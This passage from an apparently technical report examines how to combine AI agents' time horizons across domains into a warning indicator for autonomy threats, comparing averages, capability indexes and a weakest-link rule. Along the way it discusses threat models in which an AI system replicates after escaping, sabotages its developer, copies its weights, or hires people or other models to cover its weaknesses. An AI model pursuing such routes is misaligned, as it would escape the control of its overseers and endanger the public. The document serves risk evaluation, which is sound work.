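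Fitting the curve properly requires results for individual tasks, or at least for groups of easier and harder ones, but most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. In its 2025 study of nine benchmarks, METR assumed a slope (β) of 0.6 for those and searched for the h that would produce the reported score, given the lengths of the tasks. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. An agent that scores 50% has a horizon of one hour, whatever the slope. If it scores 25%, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 13 minutes, but a slope of 0.3 gives about 4 minutes. The assumed slope matters more the further the horizon is from the typical task length.

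METR tested this shortcut on its own software tasks, for which it had the full results. The two methods always agreed to within a factor of two, and usually to within 25%. This supports using the shortcut for software, where the slope is close to 0.6, but doesn't show that it works in domains with other slopes.

The same calculation gives rough horizons for the occupational suites. If every APEX-Agents task had the estimated average length of 1.8 hours, the best score of 24% would correspond to a horizon of about half an hour. A 2.5% score on projects of 11.5 hours would correspond to ten minutes. I would be especially wary of the second number, because it describes performance on tasks much shorter than a typical project in the suite. GDPval's win rates can't be converted to horizons, because a 50% win rate means parity with experts, not success on half the tasks.

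### Horizons outside software

Among METR's nine benchmarks, those for science questions, mathematics contests and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in 2025, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use through the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is uncertain because it rests on one benchmark, OSWorld, for which METR had only overall scores and took human times from the lengths of demonstrations. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a better tool for clicking might have closed some of the gap.

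Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR used a different method for Tesla's driving software and found about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. If software horizons double every four months, the ratio of software horizons to driving horizons grows about fivefold each year. Computer use had stayed about two years behind, but a developer can't assume that every weak domain will keep pace. METR had few domains with short horizons to study, and none that tested the main skills of managers or nurses.

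Software horizons have grown much longer since then. In November 2026 METR reported that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of the other domains in the example lack equally recent figures, so a developer who mixes old and new measurements could mistake a difference in dates for a difference in ability.

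Some benchmarks gave no usable horizon. METR excluded a benchmark if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, meaning that doubling the task length multiplied those models' odds of failure by less than 1.28. Questions about videos didn't meet this threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a long video doesn't necessarily need more steps of reasoning than a short one. Price was also a poor substitute for time on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where better-paid jobs weren't noticeably harder for the model. Kwa, writing for METR in 2026, still didn't know why.

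The exclusion rule may remove a lot of ordinary office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to about 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from across the economy. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. On METR's scale that is a slope of about 0.08, a third of the minimum. In roughly half of the job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

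With a slope that flat, the formula makes the 50% horizon absurdly long, at more than 100,000 times the 80% horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but the failure rate takes more than two years to halve. Both figures describe the same improvement. Doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a gain of eight to ten points a year equals four or five doublings.

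Part of the flatness could be noise, because the workers who rated the answers also supplied the task times, and errors in those times would weaken any relationship between time and success. The models also only had to produce text, whereas an agent on a long task has many more chances to go wrong. Even so, converting a pass rate on office work into hours requires checking the slope first.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

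Even in software, where human time predicts success well overall, a tenfold longer horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a statistical method used in standardised exams, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together from each candidate's right and wrong answers. Unlike METR, they estimated from the data how difficulty depends on human time.

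Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A system that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, which is also a tenfold increase, takes far more added ability.

The new and old curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. The estimates changed most for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of them moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The correction therefore matters little for software today, but it could matter in domains where agents still have horizons measured in minutes, such as dealing with people, where Agent C's horizon is 15 minutes. If difficulty is flat there too, one small improvement may be enough to raise C's horizon to half an hour, but nobody has tested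 this. There is also no reason to expect the steady relationship to continue for software tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours that METR's suite covers.

An alternative is to report estimated ability directly instead of in hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of software ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading. But ability scores have no natural unit, which makes them hard to combine across domains. A score of 3 in software would not be comparable to a score of 3 in running a business, whereas four hours of skilled work has a meaning in both.

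Another objection to human time, from Wang and colleagues, is that it mixes a task's difficulty with differences between the people timed. They instead count the steps in a task's workflow and define an agent's autonomy as the largest number of steps it can handle at a chosen success rate. A language model comparing tasks at neighbouring levels agreed with the ordering 82.6% of the time. Step counts are promising where human times are missing, but a threat model would then have to state its requirements in steps, which are much harder to estimate than the time a skilled person would need.

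For now, hours are the best available common unit, provided the developer publishes each domain's curve alongside the horizon. Readers can then see whether an agent has crossed a steep or flat part of the curve.

### Which success rate to use

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised the 50% level. His objection has force, since an accountant who gets only half the accounts right is not competent. Kwa accepts part of the point, noting that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

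Success on one try can also overstate a model's reliability. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of the tasks on an average attempt, 36.7% at least once in eight attempts, and 13.4% on all eight. With a 24% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on about one task in 90,000. Instead, it could do roughly an eighth of the tasks dependably and failed most of the others every time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's data, where repeated runs of one system on one task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

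Because results vary so little from one attempt to the next, retrying helps a would-be attacker less than simple arithmetic suggests.

The right success rate depends on how much a failed attempt would set back the AI system. A saboteur inside a developer may get only one attempt before somebody notices, so a rate of 80% or higher is more relevant. An escaped system with thousands of copies needs only one of them to succeed, so even the 20% horizon is relevant. With a slope of 0.6, Agent B's 20% horizon in software engineering would be about 40 hours, compared with 8 hours at 50%.

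The choice between 50% and 80% horizons can affect the ranking of agents only because slopes differ between domains. If every domain had the same slope, moving from 50% to 80% would divide every horizon by five, which would matter only when comparing the results with a fixed cutoff. But an agent with 50% horizons of 8 hours in two domains, with slopes of 0.6 and 0.3, has 80% horizons of about 1.6 hours and 20 minutes. This difference doesn't show up in domains where the developer had only an overall score and assumed the slope, because the 80% horizon there is just the 50% horizon divided by five.

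Horizons at higher success rates are also harder to measure. METR's curve has only two parameters, so an agent that gets better at very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon because the fitted curve flattens. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

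The success rate also depends on what counts as success. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, models produced minimally sufficient work 60% of the time, work of at least average quality 49.7% of the time, and superior work 27% of the time. Employers may care about the higher standards, but the lowest is the relevant one for most autonomy threats, because a script that copies a model's weights succeeds even if it is clumsily written.

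A reasonable default is to build the indicator on 50% horizons, which can be estimated most precisely from the data, and to publish 80% horizons beside them wherever the developer has measured the slope. For sabotage, the indicator should be built on 80% horizons, with 50% horizons published beside them.

### Domains without a valid horizon

Nguyen and Fithian offer five questions for deciding whether a horizon is valid. (1) Are the tasks representative of the real work? (2) Is one number for ability and one for difficulty enough to describe who succeeds at what? (3) Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and has someone measured it well? (4) Does human time predict difficulty? (5) Does it predict difficulty equally well across the whole range? Software passes the fourth question comfortably and the fifth only in part. Dealing with people may fail the first, for lack of tasks,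 and could easily fail the fourth, because winning over a suspicious supplier in a ten-minute call may be harder than an hour of routine correspondence.

Entering a zero for an untested domain is the worst response. If the second list of requirements for replication is right, an agent needs skill with people as well as everything else, so a zero in that domain would give all three agents an overall score of zero. The indicator would then imply that none of them could replicate, when nobody had tested their skill with people. Filling the gap with the average of the other domains is little better, because it would give Agent C about 16 hours for dealing with people, which is 64 times too high.

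A warning indicator should instead assume that the agent has the missing ability until a test shows otherwise, and label the result as provisional. On the second list, this gives upper limits of 0.5 hours for Agent A, 4 hours for Agent B and 16 hours for Agent C. A's weakness in running a business keeps its score low regardless of its skill with people, so testing that skill in A would be a waste of effort. C's score depends on the missing test, which would lower it from 16 hours to its true value of 0.25 hours.

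When a domain has plenty of tasks but success barely depends on their length, METR recommends reporting the percentage of tasks the agent completes. A weakest-link calculation can still use this result as a pass or a fail. The developer writes tasks that resemble the step in the threat model, such as persuading a simulated supplier to open an account, and sets the required success rate in advance. An agent that passes gets its score from the other domains, and one that fails is blocked on that route. A pass or a fail is harder to include in an average, because someone would first have to decide how many hours a pass is worth.

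## Averages and general capability indexes

The simplest aggregation rule is an average, which uses every score. The kind of average determines how far a long time horizon in one domain can make up for a short one in another. The arithmetic mean adds an agent's eight time horizons and divides by eight. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the eighth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting the result back into hours.

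| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 21 h | 6 h | 14.0 h |
| Geometric mean | 4.8 h | 5.7 h | 9.5 h |

Agent A comes first by the arithmetic mean and last by the geometric mean.

### Hours or doublings

A's time horizons add up to 168 hours, and 160 of those come from software engineering, AI research and cyber operations. If A lost its other five abilities completely, its arithmetic mean would fall only from 21 to 20 hours.

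The geometric mean instead gives every doubling equal weight. A's 64 hours are three doublings ahead of B's 8 in each of software engineering and AI research, and A is two doublings ahead in cyber operations, for a total of eight. A is ten doublings behind across the other five domains. The net deficit of two doublings, spread over eight domains, puts A's geometric mean a quarter of a doubling below B's.

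The geometric mean suits time horizons better than the arithmetic mean because they grow by doubling. Going from 1 hour to 2 is one doubling, and so is going from 32 hours to 64, but the second raises the arithmetic mean 32 times as much. The geometric mean also gives a more sensible trend when domains improve at different speeds. If the time horizon in one domain doubles three times a year and in another doubles once, their geometric mean doubles twice a year. Their arithmetic mean soon follows the faster domain almost exclusively, so an indicator built on it could mostly track programming.

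The arithmetic mean also depends most on the longest horizons, which are the hardest to measure. Suppose the available tasks can't measure horizons above 16 hours, as METR warned of its own suite in May 2026, and the developer records every longer horizon as 16 hours. A's arithmetic mean then drops from 21 hours to 7, while its geometric mean drops from 4.8 to 3.1.

The geometric mean has the opposite weakness of being sensitive to very short horizons, and a single zero makes it zero. If C's horizon for dealing with people were one second instead of 15 minutes, its geometric mean would fall from 9.5 hours to 4.1 hours. Yet an agent that can manage only a second of such work is hardly less useful to an attacker than one that can manage a minute. A developer who uses this mean should set a floor in advance, such as one minute, and raise any shorter horizon to it.

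Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines ten measures of autonomy with a weighted geometric mean in order to penalize lopsided systems. The penalty is mild, though, since doubling one horizon still cancels out halving another. Agent C can barely deal with people and still averages more than a working day. (Other generalized means penalize unevenness more heavily.)

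### METR's 2024 scoring scheme

METR's March 2024 example protocol contains probably the first worked scheme for turning task results into a single autonomy score. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with level L covering tasks of 4^L to 4^(L+1) minutes. Level 0 tasks, such as quick factual questions, take one to four minutes. A typical level 4 task is replicating a machine-learning paper. At level 6, the agent has to find a vulnerability in a network, write a worm to exploit it and turn the network into a botnet.

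The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the agent's repeated runs of each task to get a success rate for that task.
2. Average the success rates of all the tasks in each level.
3. Add up the seven averages to get a total level, L.
4. Convert the total into hours with H = 4^L / 60.

An agent that passes every task in levels 0, 1 and 2 and none above them gets a total of 3. Its score, H, is therefore 4³ = 64 minutes, the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Real agents fail some tasks in easier levels and pass some in harder ones, so their H is the task length at which these failures and successes balance.

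| Level | Task length | Example 1 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 min | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 min | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 15–60 min | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1–4 h | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 h | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16–64 h | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 64–256 h | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total level | | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Score | | 1.7 h | 2.8 h |

In Example 1, the agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, as one would expect. The agent in Example 4 fails 30% of tasks that take a person several minutes, yet completes 20% of those that take weeks. METR warned that evaluators should treat such a profile as a red flag and assume that its score of 2.8 hours is misleading.

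A specialist could easily produce a profile like this, because each level mixes different kinds of work. Suppose every level had equal shares of tasks from the eight domains, with lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that in each domain an agent passed every task shorter than its horizon and failed the rest. METR's score would then equal the geometric mean of the agent's horizons. Agent A would score 4.8 hours, with success rates of 1, 1, 0.86, 0.55, 0.38, 0.30 and 0 from level 0 to level 6. Agent B would score 5.7 hours, with rates of 1, 1, 1, 0.98, 0.23, 0 and 0. Although the scores are close, only A's rates decline slowly enough to look like METR's red flag.

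Agent C wouldn't trigger the red flag. Its success rate would be 87.5% at both level 2 and level 3, because it would pass every task at those levels except the ones that involve dealing with people. An evaluator who saw only the rates by level couldn't tell it apart from an agent that fails one task in eight at random. To do that, they would have to break the results down by domain as well as by length.

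METR considered using the maximum, the hardest task the agent completed, but rejected it because it is much noisier than an average. A model that had memorized one hard task from its training data could get an alarming score. Adding up the levels reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because METR had only one or two tasks at its top levels. If a level has only one task, a model that has memorized it gains a full level, which quadruples its score.

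METR had a similar reason for using the average success rate over repeated runs instead of whether the agent ever succeeded. Results under an "at least once" rule vary a lot between evaluations, and a developer can keep rerunning the tests until it gets the classification it wants. METR also argued that an agent trying to gather resources would have to chain dozens of routine tasks, so with a 10% success rate on each it would almost certainly fail. It conceded that a rise from 0% to 10% should count for more than a rise from 70% to 80%, although the sum counts them equally.

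The total also stays comparable as the suite grows. Each level has a fixed weight, so adding fifty easy tasks doesn't raise every model's score, as it would if METR reported the percentage of tasks passed. Within a level, METR suggested that a family of similar tasks should count in proportion to the logarithm of its size. But METR acknowledged that the score didn't account for how relevant each task was to the risk, and that nobody had tested whether the score tracked dangerous capability. The only threshold METR offered was very conservative. It thought a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk above 0.1%, even if the developer later scaled the model up fourfold.

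### How a general capability index works

METR could average its levels because it ran every task itself. Most published results are patchier, as developers test different models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks become useless once every new model gets nearly full marks. A general capability index gets around this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as it estimates how capable each model is. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation behind it:

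score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 points. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply than WeirdML, but over a narrower range of capability.

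Ho and colleagues fitted the index by searching for the values of C, D and α that minimized the squared differences between the predicted and real scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of the same equation, which also gives each model a 90% interval.

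The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect their tests. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model took both benchmarks, scoring 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the equation puts the third model 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 27.7 points harder, and the new model is 27.7 points more capable than the old one. In practice, many models link each pair of benchmarks, and the fit combines their slightly different estimates.

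The equation depends only on differences between C and D, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A threshold of, say, 160 points has no meaning until someone connects it to what models can do. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that horizon. This makes the index a fairly good proxy for the software ability METR had measured, but gives little evidence about how well it tracks the ability to use a screen or deal with people.

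Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Modelling assumptions determine the size of each point, even though the equation makes the points look equal. This is a serious objection to statements like "progress was twice as fast this year". It matters less for a threshold, which only requires that a higher score reliably means a more capable model, but it also applies to any estimate of when a model will cross the threshold. Anthropic, for example, projects trends on its own version of the index, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year according to figures quoted under *Over eight months of progress in two*.

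### Hidden weights

The Epoch index has weights, although nobody sets them by hand. Each benchmark contributes one score per model, so a field with many benchmarks has more influence than a field with few. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight in the index, even though the split adds no new questions.

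For example, suppose a model has scores close to 50% on four benchmarks with the same slope, one of which tests cyber operations. The fitted capability is then close to a simple average of the scores, and cyber operations count for a quarter of it. If the cyber benchmark's makers publish it as two halves, cyber operations supply two of the five scores, or 40%. The Bayesian version should have much the same problem, since it still takes one score per benchmark.

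Benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with capability also get more weight, because they measure a model's capability more precisely, provided the model is within their range. This weighting is statistically sound if all the benchmarks measure the same thing. In a risk indicator, though, it means that a domain may count for little just because its tests separate models poorly.

The benchmarks in Epoch AI's general index are a poor match for most autonomy threats. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. The mix also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the general index drew on 41 benchmarks, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven new ones would feed into it. Because the fit uses all the data at once, a model's score can shift slightly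 when other models' results are added. A developer who writes such an index into a commitment would first need to freeze a version of it.

Besides the cyber version, Epoch AI publishes indexes for mathematics and software engineering. For these two, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only that domain's benchmarks. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than expected from its general score. But Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so these figures can't show whether one domain is catching up with another. Time horizons are better suited to that comparison.

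### Scales built from single tasks

Fitting the index to individual tasks avoids the splitting problem. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) collected 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks, covering 11,891 tasks and 745 combinations of model and harness. They fitted a Rasch model, a simpler version of Epoch AI's equation that gives every task the same slope and lets only difficulty vary. Their ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch AI's, although they used a different set of benchmarks.

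Splitting a benchmark in two would not change this fit, because the tasks would stay the same. But each benchmark's weight in the fit depends on how many tasks it contains.

Function-calling tests, which check whether an agent picks the right software tool and uses it correctly, make up 18% of the tasks. Tests of navigating websites and desktop programs make up 7%. Customer support, the category in the corpus closest to dealing with people, makes up 3%.

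Like an average, a Rasch model lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another. If two agents attempt the same tasks and pass the same number, the model gives them the same ability estimate, whichever tasks they passed. An agent that fails every task involving people therefore gets the same estimate as one that fails the same number of tasks scattered across all domains.

The corpus can also be used to score models on particular kinds of work, because Krsteski and colleagues labelled each task with an occupation and an industry. Three language models voted on the labels, and at least two agreed on 88.3% of the occupations and 86.8% of the industries. To get an ability score for one kind of work, Krsteski and colleagues hold the task difficulties fixed and re-estimate the models' abilities from the relevant tasks. Their programming and mathematics scales matched Epoch AI's about as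 well as their general scale did. A developer could do the same for law or medicine, but for now the scores would rest on little data, because the legal and clinical benchmarks that Krsteski and colleagues ran themselves cover only five models, all from 2024 and 2025.

Averaging can mislead even within a single task. On a set of legal tasks with dozens of checks each, agents passed 29% of the checks on average, but they passed every check in only 0.17% of attempts. The two scoring methods ranked the agents almost identically. Partial credit therefore does little harm for ranking models, but it could put a model far above a fixed threshold even if the model almost never passes every check.

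### Choosing weights on purpose

With time horizons, the developer can at least set the weights openly. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the logarithm of each domain's time horizon by a chosen weight before adding them up. Equal weights give software engineering and AI research a combined share of 25%, and Agent A comes last. If that share rises above 31%, with the other six domains splitting the remainder equally, A overtakes B. Above 50%, A also overtakes C and comes first. Someone who cares mostly about AI research could defend 55%, and someone who cares about replication could defend 25%, so the ranking depends on a choice made before any agent is tested.

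Even with equal weights, the result depends on how finely the developer divides the work into domains. Merging the three technical domains into one, scored by their average, lowers A's geometric mean from 4.8 hours to 2.2 and its arithmetic mean from 21 hours to 10.2, below C's 13.4.

Weights should come from the threat model where possible, as with gradual loss of control, where wages serve as the weights. Most other threats have no obvious source of weights, so the best a developer can do is publish the results under several sets of weights and check whether the decision changes.

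### Do abilities rise together?

Averaging makes most sense when the domain scores are all noisy measurements of one underlying ability, because it then reduces the noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of about 11. If eight domains each had an interval that wide, with independent errors, the interval for their geometric mean would span a factor of about 2.4. Errors common to every domain, such as those from a poor harness, wouldn't cancel out.

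There is good evidence for a large common factor. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single capability number explained 81% of the variation on average. The overall trend barely depends on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. In simulations with moderate noise, the index detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where the pace hadn't changed, so a developer should treat such a signal as a reason to investigate.

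Krsteski and colleagues found a weaker common factor. They grouped their benchmarks into five kinds of work and compared 55 models across them. One shared dimension accounted for 54.8% of the variation, and three were needed to reach 80%. Across individual benchmarks, the shared dimension accounted for only 25% to 33.5%. These percentages are probably too low, because many models lacked results on many benchmarks and they filled the gaps with average values, which weakens correlations. Still, two models with the same overall score can differ a good deal in particular kinds of work.

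The differences partly reflect what each company trains for. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves locating photographs, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark. In the MESSIER corpus, the best agent's success rate on each task averaged 97% for function calling, 80% for programming and 57% for office and professional work.

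Trends may also differ between domains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check as it has in programming and mathematics. *General capability* suggests that the acceleration in 2024, which appears in both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, could come from a measurement problem they share. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears.

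### Where averages fit

Even if abilities share a common factor and rise together over the years, a particular agent can lack one that a threat requires, so an average can be misleading for some threats. A's arithmetic mean is 21 hours, but its limit for self-sustaining replication is half an hour. C's geometric mean is 9.5 hours, but its limit is 15 minutes if replication requires dealing with people. In both cases, a warning based on the average would come too early. For automated AI research, a warning could come too late, because A reaches 64 hours in the two relevant domains but its geometric mean is 4.8 hours.

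An average works best for gradual loss of control, because progress in one large occupation can make up for a lack of progress in another. The developer can average success rates, weighted by wages, to estimate roughly what share of paid work AI could do. This estimate is easier to interpret than an average number of hours. A general capability index can help assess the AI research threat, since it closely tracks software ability and Cunningham and colleagues already state their condition for self-reinforcing progress in points of Epoch AI's index.

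For replication and sabotage, averaging is appropriate only within each domain, where the tasks sample the same kind of work and one lucky success shouldn't decide the score. A general index can still help a developer decide when to run more expensive tests of the specific abilities. A sharp rise in the index is a good reason to run them early, but a low score doesn't justify skipping them. Epoch AI points out that a highly specialized model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its field.

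## Taking the weakest domain

Under the weakest-link rule, an agent's score is its lowest time horizon among the required domains. If a threat requires all eight domains, Agent B scores 4 hours, Agent A 0.5 hours and Agent C 0.25 hours. Agent B, which ranked last by the arithmetic mean, now ranks first with a score eight times Agent A's.

The rule has some practical advantages over an average. It requires a list of necessary domains but no weights. The same domain is lowest whether scores are in hours or doublings. Merging Agent A's three technical domains into one, which more than halved its geometric mean, leaves its minimum at 0.5 hours. The developer also learns which abilities to retest first in the agent's next version, which for Agent A are running a business and dealing with people.

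However, the score depends heavily on the choice of domains. Adding a domain can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a developer who wants a low score can get one by adding an irrelevant domain where its agent is weak. If the three agents were no better at making coffee than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, adding coffee-making as a ninth domain would give all of them a score of about two minutes.

### Gaps that someone else can fill

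When every ability is essential (an AND structure), an agent that lacks one gains nothing from progress in the other domains. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from legal research, where a high score for quantitative work can't make up for an untraceable citation, although averaging the scores would let it do so.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) effectively applies a weakest-link test to general intelligence. It proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system that beats the median person on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, while one that falls short on any would probably struggle in some.

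Most people would fail this test. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one in eleven would be. But many people who fail can still run a business or rent a server, because they work around their weaknesses or get help.

Agent C could do the same. METR's definition of autonomy includes systems that hire people, and 15 minutes' worth of skill with people may be enough to hire someone through a website. The helper wouldn't need to be very good, either. Gans and Goldfarb point out in *O-Ring Automation* that when machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend the freed time on the rest. Someone who only has to make C's phone calls can spend all day on them.

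C could also use another model. If it passed its conversations to Agent B, the pair's lowest time horizon across the eight domains would be 4 hours, 16 times C's own. Or it could use the supplier's website, as in the replication example.

Developers already build workarounds like these into ordinary products. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls them "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't store long-term memories can keep a long record of its work in its context window, the text it can read at once. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this brittle and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. But many steps in a threat take much less time.

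A developer should therefore apply the weakest-link rule to the whole system, including any tools, models and people the agent could realistically enlist. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing whole systems, because separating a model from its tools is becoming impractical and results for the model alone wouldn't represent the system in use.

A low minimum score is also weak evidence of safety when the harm consists of breaking something. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the economic benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. Someone could use an AI system that was superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system, even if it was very bad at working with office documents.

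### The chance of completing the whole plan

The minimum can be much higher than the probability that a plan succeeds, though the two are easy to confuse. If a plan has four independent steps and an agent succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes the plan 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. With ten such steps, the chance drops to 11%. The minimum is 80% in both cases.

If the steps aren't independent, the agent's chance of completing all four could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It would be 80% if the agent always succeeded or failed at all four steps together, and 20% if no two steps ever failed in the same attempt. The lowest domain score is therefore the highest possible estimate of the agent's success rate, since no plan can succeed more often than its least reliable step.

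The difference is also large when measured in hours. An agent with an 8-hour horizon in each of four domains has a weakest-link score of 8 hours. To have an even chance of completing a plan with one independent step in each domain, it must succeed at each step 84% of the time. With the slope of 0.6 typical of software tasks, it reaches that rate only on steps that would take a person about 70 minutes or less.

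Retries narrow the gap between the minimum and the product if the agent can tell when a step has failed. Two independent attempts at each step would raise the success rate per step from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing the plan from 41% to 85%. Real attempts are less independent, so the gain would be smaller. The product is the better measure for sabotage, where one failure may expose the agent. The minimum is more useful for a system that can keep trying, because it shows which ability is most likely to stop the system.

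### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Measurement error also tends to make the weakest-link rule's result too low. Suppose an agent's true time horizon is 8 hours in all eight domains, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. About two-thirds of the measurements will then fall between 5.7 and 11.3 hours. The rule selects the lowest one, which will usually be below 8 hours because of the error.

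The lowest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, that is 0.71 doublings, or a factor of 1.6, so the agent typically scores about 4.9 hours instead of 8. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, the warning comes about two and a half months late. The errors could easily be larger. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, which would make the lowest score too low by a factor of 2.4.

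The bias is larger when more domains score close to the lowest. With errors of half a doubling, Agent C's score would be about right on average, because dealing with people is six doublings below everything else and no plausible error would make another domain the lowest. Agent B has four domains tied at 4 hours, so its lowest measurement would average about 2.8 hours. The rule therefore most underestimates balanced agents, which it should be best at identifying.

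Only independent errors cause this bias. A poor harness that halves every measurement does no more harm to the minimum than to an average.

The simplest remedy is to include only the domains that the threat requires, as the developer should do anyway. With eight equal domains, the lowest measurement is too low by a factor of 1.6; with four, the factor is 1.4.

Another option is to report the second-lowest domain, which cuts the factor to 1.3 for eight equal domains. But this changes the assumption about the threat, because it allows an agent to lack any one ability. Agent C's score rises from 0.25 to 16 hours, which is right if someone can fill any single gap but badly wrong if dealing with people is essential. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests a similar measure, the tenth-percentile score, for benchmarks made up of many tasks. With only eight domains, the tenth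 percentile falls between the lowest and second-lowest scores.

Reynolds describes a way to remove the bias by splitting the test runs. The developer uses half of them to find the weakest domain and the other half to measure it, so the bad luck that got a domain selected doesn't affect its score. However, each half has fewer runs, so it is noisier, and the result estimates the true level of the domain that looked weakest, which may not be the weakest one.

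Pooling makes better use of the data. The developer moves each domain's estimate towards the agent's average across domains, and further when random error could explain most of the differences. Suppose Agent B's figures were measurements with errors of half a doubling. Those errors alone would produce almost as much variation as there is between its 4-hour and 8-hour domains, so pooling would raise its lowest estimate from 4 hours to about 5.4. Agent C's estimate for dealing with people would rise only from 15 minutes to 18.

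Pooling can hide a modest but real weakness, which would make the warning come early rather than late. That is usually the better mistake for an early-warning indicator, so pooling over the essential domains seems the best default. If only two or three domains are essential, there is little to pool, and the developer should put the effort into more test runs instead.

### Generalized means

Some threats fall between the extremes, because strength in one domain can make up for part of a weakness in another but not all of it. The generalized mean covers these cases with a single formula. For n domains with time horizons h₁ to hₙ, it is

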